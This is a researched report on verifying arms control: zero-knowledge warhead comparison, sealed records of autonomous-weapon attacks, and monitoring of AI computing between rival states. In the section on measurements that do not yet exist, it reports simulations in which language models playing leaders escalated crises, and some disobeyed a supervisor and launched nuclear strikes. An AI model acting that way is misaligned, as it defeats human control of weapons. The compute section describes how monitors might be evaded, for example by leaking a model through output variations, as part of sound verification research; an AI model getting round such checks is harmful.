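*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of ten objects and a β of 0.1, for which the result is 0.19. A second independent round would reduce this to about 0.04.

### What noise can hide or reveal

Neutrons strike the detectors at random, so a detector that should count 1,000 bubbles will typically be off by about √1,000, or 32. This noise could reveal the design. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles into the central detector and exactly 300 into a corner one, only the bubbles added during the measurement would vary, typically by about √300, or 17, in the centre and √700, or 26, in the corner. After many measurements, the inspector could reconstruct the image from the size of these errors. The preload must therefore also vary at random, so that the typical error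 is 32 in every detector.

Noise can also hide a small substitution. An excess of 150 bubbles is nearly five times the typical error, but an excess of 30 would be unremarkable. Raising N_max from 1,000 to 5,000 cuts the typical error from 3.2 to 1.4 per cent of the total. Using more detectors also helps. Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated replacing the tungsten rings of a test object with lead in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. They set the alarm to wrongly reject 5 per cent of genuine objects. With 60 to 65 detectors, it missed fewer than 1 per cent of the fakes.

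### The Princeton and MIT experiments

Philippe and colleagues tested the bubble detectors at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A pattern of five-centimetre steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood stood in for a warhead, with seven detectors in a row behind it. For each object, they added up ten exposures of about four minutes, which gave an N_max of 1,191.

For an object identical to the reference, the chance of getting totals at least as uneven as those measured was 47 per cent, so they were not suspicious. The team then swapped the cubes from left to right, and in other runs added or removed one steel cube. In each case the chance of a genuine object giving such uneven totals was less than one in a thousand trillion. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, as the corresponding chance was 1.3 per cent. That object would have failed a test with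 a 5 per cent false alarm rate but passed one with a 1 per cent rate.

The experiment tested the measurement fairly but covered only part of the protocol. It used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Every detector carried the complement of the reference object, so the experiment did not test the inspector's random choice.

Isotopes are also hard to tell apart with fast neutrons, so a host might substitute a less valuable grade of uranium or plutonium. The Princeton researchers proposed adding lower-energy neutrons to detect such a substitution. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed using nuclear resonance instead in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). Each isotope absorbs and re-emits high-energy photons at characteristic energies. A photon beam passes through the warhead and then strikes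 a foil containing the same isotopes. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the fewer photons at that isotope's characteristic energies reach the foil, and the less the foil re-emits.

Inspectors measure the foil's emissions but don't know how thick the foil is. The same signal could come from a thick warhead with one foil or a thinner warhead with another, so it doesn't reveal how much uranium the warhead contains. But if the template and the inspected object give the same signal with the same foil, they should contain the same amount of uranium in the path of the beam. Inspectors can repeat the measurement from random angles to check the shape.

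Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tried this with plates of depleted uranium between sheets of plastic that stood in for explosives. They compared the objects' emissions at uranium's energies and set the alarm at a difference of three standard deviations. Replacing all the uranium with lead gave differences of 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations. Replacing half of it gave 4.6, which an alarm set at five would have missed. When they measured a genuine object again the next day, the difference was 1.7, mostly because the beam had changed.

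Each measurement took about an hour, but the plates were much thinner than a warhead. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility with a far stronger beam and ten times as many detectors would cost about $5 million and could check a uranium design from one angle in 15 to 20 minutes. The most difficult plutonium design would take about five hours.

The MIT method is not strictly zero-knowledge because the inspector sees a whole spectrum. He might calculate the thickness of both the foil and the warhead from several emission peaks. The host can prevent this by placing plates of warhead material in the beam without revealing their thickness. The inspector could then calculate at most the combined thickness of the warhead and plates, which is only an upper limit for the warhead.

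### The Sandia review

A panel that included radiation and cryptography specialists at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the Princeton protocol. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues object that small physical errors could reveal the secret image. If the beam delivers only 90 per cent of the agreed neutrons in the example above, the totals fall to 970 in the centre, 950 at the sides and 930 in the corners, forming a faint copy of the preload. If the beam fails completely, the inspector sees the whole preload. A slightly misplaced warhead would produce bright and dark edges. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many inspections.

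The panel also thought inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a fake, to be sure it works, but a failed match reveals part of the preload. A computer can repeat a cryptographic proof in seconds, but each of these measurements could take tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors could not repeat them many times for each warhead.

Some of these problems have partial solutions. The panel suggested shuffling the detectors before counting them, so that an unexpected total does not show which part of the warhead it came from. Glaser and Goldston proposed photographing the detectors without developing the film in a 2015 presentation, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. The host could privately check the detectors for accidentally leaked information before releasing them, and the inspector could then develop the film to check that nobody had altered the detectors.

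This would let an honest host stop an accidental leak, but it could also let a dishonest one cancel a test that had exposed a fake. With one template and one fake, a host allowed to cancel three bad results would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. A treaty would have to limit cancellations strictly or count them as failures.

Despite its objections, the panel thought the inspector's last-minute choice could be valuable with any kind of detector. That choice lets an inspector gain confidence in a measurement that the host controls, and the lack of such confidence has been the main weakness of information barriers.

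### Tests from 2018 to 2026

Danagoulian's group at MIT later turned to slower neutrons, which uranium and plutonium isotopes absorb at particular energies. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) simulated the method, and a later experiment used it to compare real objects. As with the photon beam, a hidden filter lets the inspector infer only upper limits. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter would make those limits too loose to reveal anything useful.

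The latest version is again an information barrier, but without computer chips. Kowitt and colleagues built it from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test separately. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so the circuit can select neutrons of particular energies by their arrival time. It counts neutrons only in time windows the two sides have agreed on, and shows the count on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts handle the raw signal, which could contain secrets.

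At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the team used plates of highly enriched uranium as the genuine object and depleted uranium as the fake, with a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. Repeated measurements of the enriched uranium agreed, and the depleted uranium gave a different result. The design makes the counting circuit much easier to check, but someone could still tamper with the detector, its power supply or the neutron generator, which the team leaves to later work. Neither this experiment nor the two described above used a real warhead, so weapons laboratories would still have to test the methods on classified designs.

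### Is the template a warhead?

These comparisons show at most that an object matches the template. The Sandia panel pointed out that even if every object a host had ever declared were identical, they could all be empty containers. An inspector therefore needs some other reason to believe that the template is genuine.

The most common proposal is to take the template from a deployed missile. Vavrek and colleagues describe an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site, where the inspector would pick the warhead. A state is unlikely to put fakes on missiles it relies on for defence. Even if 5 missiles in 100 carried fakes, a warhead picked at random would have a 95 per cent chance of being real. If the inspector picked three, the chance that all were fake would be about 1 in 16,000, and if only some were fake, the three would not all match.

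This works well for warheads that are on missiles, but each design needs its own template, and retired models and short-range weapons kept in storage may not be on any launcher. Inspectors would also have to guard the template on its way from the launch site to the laboratory and then between inspections, possibly for years. If the host replaced it with a fake, other fakes could match it. Vavrek and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, because a full solution would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its warheads.

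Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have tried to do without a template. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, argue that inspectors cannot be sure a template is genuine and that a template might leak secrets. They trained a neural network on simulated neutron counts from real and fake warheads. The fakes included one with uranium enriched to 49 per cent instead of 96, and another missing 4 of its 12 kilograms of uranium. They placed a plastic wall with 400 holes between the warhead and the detectors, and plugged 60 per cent of the holes in a random pattern that the inspector doesn't know.

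The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. Lyu and colleagues intended this, because a test that ignores shape cannot reveal it. But because the network in effect checks only mass and enrichment, a host with spare weapons-grade uranium could hand that over and keep the warhead. The test would still show that the state had given up enough material for a bomb, which may be what matters most in a treaty on nuclear material, though not that it had one fewer warhead ready to use. The method has been tested only in simulations, which depend on the host's declaration of its materials.

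None of these methods detects warheads that the host hides, so the problem of completeness remains. A state could prove that it had dismantled 100 genuine warheads while hiding ten more in a bunker. Glaser and Goldston called this problem very important but left it outside their project.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that states exchange encrypted data on their warheads and track them, alongside other methods of verification. A state can use cryptography to commit to a list of its warheads and their locations without revealing the list. Inspectors could later ask to see particular entries and check them on site, and the state could not change the list to fit what they found. But inspectors or intelligence services would still have to find any warhead the state left off the list.

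## Autonomous weapons: checking software that can change after an inspection

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator's intervention. Many governments want a rule that keeps humans in control of attacks, but nobody has a reliable way to check compliance with such a rule. A software update can turn an armed drone into a different kind of weapon without changing how it looks, whereas a warhead or missile that inspectors have checked stays the same unless somebody swaps it.

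A remotely operated drone already carries most of the equipment it would need to act alone. In some designs, the computer finds, tracks and ranks targets, then waits for a person to approve the attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that removing the approval step could be as simple as throwing a switch in the software. A witness on the ground would see the same aircraft and the same crater whether or not a person had approved the attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how involved humans were in a particular attack.

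Inspectors could ask to read a drone's code to check that nothing in it lets the drone fire by itself, but the owner could install a different version the next day. The inspectors could also miss something, because a complex program can hide an unused function almost anywhere. The owner also has good reason to refuse, since an enemy could learn from the code how the drone recognises targets and therefore how to fool it. Gubrud and Altmann concluded that verifying the absence of an autonomous option in software is virtually impossible, and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive.

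Fermenters that can make either vaccine or anthrax pose a similar problem, but to switch between them the owner has to clean the tank and grow a different culture. A state might convert thousands of drones overnight by changing their software, so its rivals could have no warning before the first attack.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, therefore proposed checking who controlled each attack instead of what each drone could do. Their treaty would require a person to choose every target and decide on every attack. It would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, because people react too slowly to stop them. A person would still have to supervise these defences, and they could never be used against people.

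When an operator ordered an attack, the control console would save what the screen had shown, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box" attached to the console, with hardware and software that anyone could examine, would store only the time and a hash of the record.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a hash beginning d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. A state that hands over a hash therefore commits itself to one exact version of a file without revealing the file.

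The console's box would also send the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone, which would record the launch separately. On periodic visits, inspectors from a treaty organisation would download the entries and check that both boxes were working and properly installed.

### One disputed strike

Suppose a drone destroys a truck near a border on 3 May and kills six people. The neighbouring state says that they were farm workers and that a computer chose them as targets. The glass boxes recorded that the console sealed its record at 14:02:07 and the drone fired at 14:02:09. Inspectors download both entries in July.

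When the neighbour complains in September, the treaty organisation asks for the record. The owner hands over a file in which an officer studies the truck on a screen and presses a button. Inspectors compute the file's hash and find that it matches the one they collected in July.

The match shows that nobody has altered the file since July. If nobody tampered with the boxes before then, it also shows that the file existed two seconds before the launch, so the owner did not invent it in September to answer the accusation. The drone's copy of the entry shows that the drone was in contact with that console.

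None of this shows that the record was accurate when the box sealed it. A computer could have chosen the truck while an officer pressed a dummy button in front of the camera. Faking this for every attack would take a lot of work, and each fake would have to match the wreckage and the weather. It would be easier to have an officer approve whatever the computer proposed. The video would then be genuine, but the human decision would be a formality. Gubrud and Altmann try to rule this out by requiring that the commander have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. A record can show that this information was on the screen, but it can't show whether the commander considered it.

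The match also does not show that the owner recorded every attack. Each possible result leaves room for argument:

| Inspectors find | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A matching record, sealed before the launch | An officer chose the truck | The officer approved the computer's choice without checking it |
| A file that does not match the hash | A fault damaged the file | The owner edited it |
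| A launch with no order | A fault erased the order | The drone chose its own target |
| No entry at all | The drone belonged to someone else | The owner used an unregistered drone |

Inspectors might be able to settle the last case with missile fragments or radar tracks. For the first, they would have to interview the officer or look for patterns, such as hundreds of approvals that each took two seconds.

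The proposal also protects secrets less well than Gubrud and Altmann suggest. Each entry in the organisation's database includes a time, so a thief who stole the database would learn when and how often the state had attacked, and not just get "strings of gibberish" as they say. They also want the state to be able to reveal only selected details of an attack, which it cannot do with one hash of the whole record because inspectors need the entire file to recompute it. The state would have to hash the video, the commands and the identity codes separately, adding a secret random number to each short item so that nobody could guess it by trial and error.

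Under the proposal, the organisation would ask for a record only when it had evidence of an illegal attack. It could also open a few records at random. If 20 of 1,000 attacks were carried out without an order, opening 30 records at random would have about a 46 per cent chance of including a record of at least one of them. That could be enough to deter a state with three times as much to lose as to gain, but only if the records show the violation and cover all the attacks.

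### Checks that do not depend on the software

A ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be much easier to verify. Gubrud and Altmann point out that most such vehicles have no room for a pilot or driver, so an inspector could recognise one by looking at it. But governments would also have to give up the remotely operated drones that their armies already rely on.

Limiting the number of drones would limit the damage they could do, whether people or software controlled them. Inspectors could count large drones at declared bases, much as INF inspectors counted missiles. Small drones would be harder to count because thousands can fit in an ordinary warehouse.

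Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate are easier to check from outside, because wreckage ten kilometres beyond the permitted area is evidence of a violation regardless of what the software was doing. Investigators would need to know the permitted area, but no army wants to publish it before an attack. An army could instead hand over a hash of the map beforehand and reveal the map only if someone questioned the attack.

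Outsiders may also be able to detect autonomy from how a weapon behaves. A drone that keeps hunting moving vehicles after jamming has cut its radio link is probably choosing its own targets, unless someone is steering it through a fibre-optic cable. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need long development and testing on a scale that is hard to hide. But satellite images of a drone on a test range cannot show whether a person is flying it. By contrast, a single long flight could expose a missile banned by the INF Treaty.

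Fujimoto and Benz describe confidence-building measures as ways to reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. States might explain how they test weapons, for example, or set up a channel for reporting accidents. Such disclosures are weak evidence of compliance because each state decides what to show. They could still prevent a malfunction from starting a war, particularly if sealed records supported the state's account of what went wrong.

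Treaties on landmines and cluster bombs provide for investigations of suspected violations, and a monitoring project run by non-governmental organisations has become the treaties' unofficial verification system. This works partly because a mine in the ground is evidence of a violation. After an autonomous attack, investigators would need the owner's records or a witness from the control room as well as physical evidence.

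### Rules that nobody can verify

A rule can influence states even if nobody can check whether they follow it. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and on blinding lasers. None of these bans has compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. A ban on autonomous weapons would give officers grounds to refuse an order and engineers grounds to report a secret project. It would also make such weapons harder to test or export openly.

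The objection is that such a rule binds only honest states. Few armies thought they needed blinding lasers to win a war, but a swarm that can attack warships faster than human operators could direct it might decide a battle. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge this temptation. Under the deterrence formula, if a caught violator loses 30, deterring a state that would gain 1 from cheating requires a detection probability of only about 3 per cent, while deterring one that would gain 60 requires 67 per cent. An honest state that fears such a swarm may also prepare autonomous software of its own, in case the rule fails.

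The physicists Gubrud and Altmann reply in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that evidence collected after an attack, routine inspections and national intelligence together should make the risks of cheating greater than its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". This is plausible for weapons that hunt individual people, where the military gain is smaller and the public reaction could be severe. It is less convincing for attacks on major weapons, and they concede in their other paper that matters of strategic concern may need stronger measures. The Soviet biological programme also shows the risk of relying on insiders to reveal cheating, since tens of thousands of people worked in it for years before one defected.

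### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, as governments do in the talks on biological weapons.

The drafts from these talks leave checking to the states that own the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the convention's group of governmental experts, does not provide for international inspections or a verification body. Under the draft, states should review the legality of their own weapons, and do so again after changes that significantly affect how the weapons select and attack targets. This covers software updates, but the reviewer works for the government that made the update. States must also have internal procedures for investigating possible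 violations. They should limit each weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, but they don't have to tell anyone those limits.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained in January that previously agreed wording on traceability was missing. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack a target, which sealed records are meant to provide.

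The group changed the draft again in its last week. The December version had told states to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026) records that on 3 September the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Without that paragraph, inspectors have less to check before a weapon is used.

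The next day the chair explained that the group's definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A drone with a dormant autonomous mode would therefore seem to count. This closes a loophole, but it makes the definition depend on capabilities that inspectors cannot establish. In the same United Nations transcript, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. It also said that references to human control do not mean constant direct control of a weapon.

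The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. When the chair presented it a week later, he listed a definition, legal prohibitions, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but not international verification. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* also records Russia's view that each state should decide what form human control takes. That would leave inspectors without a common standard.

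The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

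The ICRC (2026), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Violations of such a ban might be somewhat easier to investigate, because investigators could tell from the victims what kind of target had been hit. They would still have to establish that no human had chosen the target.

The instrument that seems to be emerging would allow some autonomous attacks, whereas Gubrud and Altmann wanted a human to decide on each attack. A lawful autonomous attack would have no final human order to seal, so the useful record would be the limits the commander set beforehand and the version of the software that had passed review.

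### Measurements that do not yet exist

Inspectors could distinguish an SS-20 missile from an SS-25 by counting neutrons, but no test yet shows in advance whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz therefore argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in developing the verification methods that arms control lacks. Researchers are trying to explain how neural networks work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

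The owner may not know how its system will behave either. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 study escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. These were simulations with models that are now old, but they illustrate how a government could honestly declare that its system will not attack without permission and be wrong, a problem that missile inspectors did not have.

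Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to define dangerous capabilities precisely and develop safeguards that resist tampering. They also call for agreements on which parts of a system, such as its code, training data or logs, states can open to inspection without exposing secrets. They consider human oversight critical until there are accepted definitions.

They also suggest limiting the computing power used for military AI, because inspectors could measure it. They think computing power may be more closely tied to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and propose experiments to test this. Such a limit seems more promising for large systems that advise commanders than for drones, since software that recognises a tank can run on a small chip.

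Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that military AI may be even harder to verify than biological weapons, because software is intangible, changes quickly and has many civilian uses. They argue that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. That is a good reason to fund research on verification, but the research may still fail. Even a perfect test would apply only to the version of the software that researchers had examined, so inspectors would also need a trustworthy way to tell which version the drone was running.

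## Monitoring AI computing between rival states

Training a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of what AI can do, takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months, whereas a drone can run its targeting software on one small chip. Most proposals for verifying an agreement on advanced AI therefore start by finding the specialised chips and accounting for their use.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare how easily inspectors could monitor the things an AI developer needs. Almost every industry uses electricity, so accounting for all of it would mean intruding on almost every industry. Algorithms and data take up so little space that inspectors would have little chance of finding them. AI chips are easier to monitor because they have fewer other uses than electricity and thousands of them fill a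 building. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) adds that governments can restrict who buys the chips and that inspectors can, in principle, count the calculations they perform.

Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months. This spares universities and ordinary businesses from inspection, but it leaves out small models and small deployments of powerful ones. The limit also becomes less effective over time. According to Ansari, the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep an ability out of reach indefinitely, but they hope that monitoring the frontier would give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences.

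The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it. Counting chips does reveal little about their use, since the same building may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency at night. But Baker and colleagues want to check what the chips did as well as count them, and nuclear inspectors have long tracked material in a civilian industry.

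### One declared training run

Suppose two rival states agree that every large model must pass certain safety tests before wide release. One of them has a data centre with 30,000 chips. The operator declares that for 90 days it will use 20,000 chips to train a model and 8,000 to serve customers, with 2,000 idle or under repair. Baker and colleagues propose that the other state check that this work is what the operator says it is, that the data centre ran no other large job, and that the operator's country has no large hidden stock of chips.

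A full declaration would contain the company's most valuable secrets, including its training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The operator would therefore send them only to a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both states guard. The inspecting state supplies and runs the machines, while the inspected state controls what information leaves the cluster, which might be only "pass" or "fail".

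During training, the operator saves 2,000 snapshots of the model and hands over a hash of each. The inspecting state later picks intervals between snapshots at random. For each interval, the trusted cluster loads the earlier snapshot, repeats the declared calculations and compares the result with the next snapshot. If the operator falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false interval. Repeating those 60 would take 3 per cent of the original computation, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips could do in about 54 days.

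A match is good evidence but not proof. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the comparison has to tolerate small discrepancies. A dishonest operator may also be able to construct records that pass the test without doing the declared work, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for detecting such records as an unsolved problem. Once the snapshots have passed, the trusted cluster can run the safety tests on the finished model. Verification cannot establish whether those tests measure the danger correctly.

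To look for undeclared work, the inspecting state adds up chip-hours:

| Declared use | Chips | Chip-hours in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 20,000 | 43.2 million |
| Serving customers | 8,000 | 17.3 million |
| Idle or under repair | 2,000 | 4.3 million |
| Total | 30,000 | 64.8 million |

Power meters give an independent estimate of how heavily the chips were used. If that estimate is uncertain by 5 per cent, about 3.2 million chip-hours could go undetected, equal to 1,500 chips running for the whole period, which would be too few for a large training run. But in a data centre with 300,000 chips, the same 5 per cent would equal 15,000 chips, almost as many as the declared run used. Large plutonium plants have the same problem, since a small percentage error there can cover a large amount of material.

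To find hidden stocks, inspectors could track chips from the factory to the scrapyard and check random samples along the way. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including a missing one. But the country must declare its opening stock honestly, as North Korea had to for its plutonium accounts. Companies bought millions of chips before anyone kept such a register, and Baker and colleagues say only that inspectors could perhaps trace many of them afterwards.

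A cheating state has to defeat only one of these checks. If the system would catch 90 per cent of false declarations, 80 per cent of undeclared jobs in known data centres and 30 per cent of hidden chip stocks, a sensible cheater would hide chips, and the system would catch it only about 30 per cent of the time. Smaller violations of different kinds can also add up to a large one. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at, for example, half the treaty's limit.

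### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle provide evidence on all of these points.

Security features inside the chips would give the most complete view. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing that data to each other. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic for confidential safety tests. A chip with such features could sign a record that a particular program and set of data produced a particular model.

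The inspecting state would then have to trust a chip in its rival's building. Intel reported that researchers in 2024 found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of these security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps record some of the data that pass between AI chips, so inspectors do not have to rely on the chips themselves. Inspectors compare the recorded traffic with what the declared work should have produced. The best taps would cover every connection between chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary parts to make room for them. Taps placed further from the chips are easier to add to existing data centres but miss more of the traffic.

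Analog sensors outside the chip measure its power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions. In the example above, they provide the estimate of total work, which complements repeating parts of the declared calculations. The sensors can be simple, but a precise estimate might require one per chip, or millions in all.

The remaining layers rely on people. Published credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A whistleblower programme could offer rewards and anonymity, and have inspectors meet employees regularly in person so that an employer could not easily silence them. If each of 500 people who knew of a violation had a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 63 per cent. With 50 people it would be about 10 per cent, and AI companies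 may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept its secret despite having tens of thousands of employees.

Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions between their accounts. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues recommend against developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can also look for violations without the inspected state's cooperation, as American agencies did with Russia's 9M729 missile. However, a government that finds a violation this way may be unable to show the evidence to anyone else.

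### How much six layers are worth

Suppose that each layer misses half of all violations, that it raises a false alarm against 5 per cent of compliant states, and that the layers' errors are independent. The chance that all six miss a violation is

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 per cent. The chance that at least one of them accuses a compliant state is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or 26 per cent. Six mediocre checks can therefore make a very sensitive system, but one that raises a false alarm against a compliant state about once in every four rounds of checking. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by waiting until several layers agree. The last column below assumes, as in earlier examples, that 5 per cent of states are cheating:

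| Layers that must raise an alarm | Violations missed | False alarms | Chance of cheating after a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1.6% | 26% | 16% |
| At least two | 11% | 3.3% | 59% |
| At least three | 34% | 0.2% | 94% |

If exactly one of the six layers raises an alarm, the probability of cheating falls from 5 to about 2 per cent. A compliant state has a 23 per cent chance of setting off exactly one layer, while a cheating state has only a 9 per cent chance because it would usually set off more. This holds only when the layers are equally reliable, which is not always the case. For example, copies of a secret training log brought by an engineer deserve more weight than an odd reading on a power meter.

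The figure of 1.6 per cent is too low because the layers share weaknesses. Suppose that in one case in ten a cheater can evade all six layers, and that each layer still misses half of violations overall. The chance that all six miss a violation rises to about 11 per cent, roughly seven times the original figure.

Some of the layers share weaknesses. A small team of loyal and closely watched employees could defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and much of the intelligence work at once. Taps and meters monitor only the data centres where inspectors have installed them, so they can't detect hidden ones. Several technical layers might also depend on the same trusted cluster or chip supplier. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", which seems fair for their technical methods but too generous for the layers that rely on staff. However, they rightly note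 that tampering with chips or sensors takes engineers, each of whom might talk.

Because so many things can cause false alarms, most findings will be ambiguous, so Baker and colleagues propose responding in steps. Suppose the meters in the example show 8 per cent more power use than the declared work explains. The cause might be a secret job, an inefficient program or a badly calibrated meter. The inspecting state would first ask for a written explanation, before disclosing the detailed readings. It could then repeat more of the calculations from the weeks in question, or install extra sensors in one hall. If doubts remained, it could demand a temporary shutdown of part of the data centre, and after that impose partial penalties. Unlike the early steps, a shutdown could do an innocent operator serious harm, so the states would have to agree in advance how much evidence justifies one.

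### What is ready

Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative and found that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. Combined with newer work on taps and cryptographic proofs, the picture in late 2026 is roughly this:

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Already exist, but separately at each company |
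| Power metering to find large computing sites | Usable now |
| Recognising AI training from power and network data | Works with cooperative operators, unproven against cheats |
| Taps on a data centre's outside connections | Detailed design and software simulation |
| Tamper-resistant counting of calculations on the chip | Needs years of research |
| Cryptographic proof of a whole frontier training run | Far too slow |

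Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but no one has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. No one has published a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use either, so the 5 per cent in the calculation above is a placeholder. Governments would need a measured figure before accusing anyone on such evidence.

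Chips already contain counters that engineers use to find faults, but a chip's owner can access them through the chip's own software. According to an estimate Ansari quotes, tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop. They would take another four years to spread widely enough. A programme that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that more countries may make advanced chips by then, which would make it harder to get the counters into all of those chips.

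Ansari suggests making the task easier by aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, instead of hardware that is impossible to tamper with. Nuclear inspectors' seals work this way, since a state can cut one but the inspectors will know.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to network taps. Every cable between a data centre and the outside world would pass through a gateway that hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. That state could later pick some of the hashes and have a trusted facility examine the original data. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much data the centre handles.

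Neither state has to trust a processor that the other supplies. An optical splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes sends a copy of the signal to the inspected state, which can then confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the gateway needs random numbers, each state commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two so that neither state can control the result.

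The gateway would make it hard to get the results of a secret calculation out of the building, though it would not stop the calculation itself. The largest remaining leak is through small variations in a model's output, which inspectors can't reproduce exactly and which could carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a very large data centre could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could close most of this gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published some in April 2026. The team has only simulated the gateway so far. It expects a demonstration device, which could settle whether the idea works, to cost only about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

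An operator could attach to its result a zero-knowledge proof that the declared calculation produced it. This mathematical technique, on which the warhead protocol was modeled, requires neither a trusted cluster nor trusted chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey that includes its own measurements, shows that such a proof takes seconds at most to check but much longer to produce. Proving that a model with 13 billion parameters processed one text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) takes almost 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of a model takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

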